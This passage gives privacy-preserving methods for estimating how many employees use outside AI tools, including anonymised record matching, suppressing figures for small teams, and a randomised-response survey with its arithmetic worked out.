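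The team needs only four counts (60, 400, 20 and 400) and no names. Someone outside the employees' line of management can match the records using coded identifiers, keep the counts and delete the matched list. The team can limit the network data to the service name and date. Small teams should not get their own figure, because one case in a team of five is easy to identify. Following up with individuals could also force a blind employee who relies on AI to disclose a disability to explain a visit. The law on monitoring staff differs between countries, so the company should take legal advice and tell employees about the matching before it starts.

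An anonymous survey avoids the matching and can cover private phones, but people may still hide what they do. Gillespie and colleagues think their own anonymous figures may be too low for this reason. Randomised response gives people more protection. Each employee privately flips a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails, so a "yes" doesn't show that someone has used an outside tool. If 15% have used one, about 57.5% will say yes, and the team recovers the true share as 2 × 57.5% − 100%. The coin adds noise, so the team would need about 3,100 answers to match the precision of an ordinary survey of 400 people who all told the truth.
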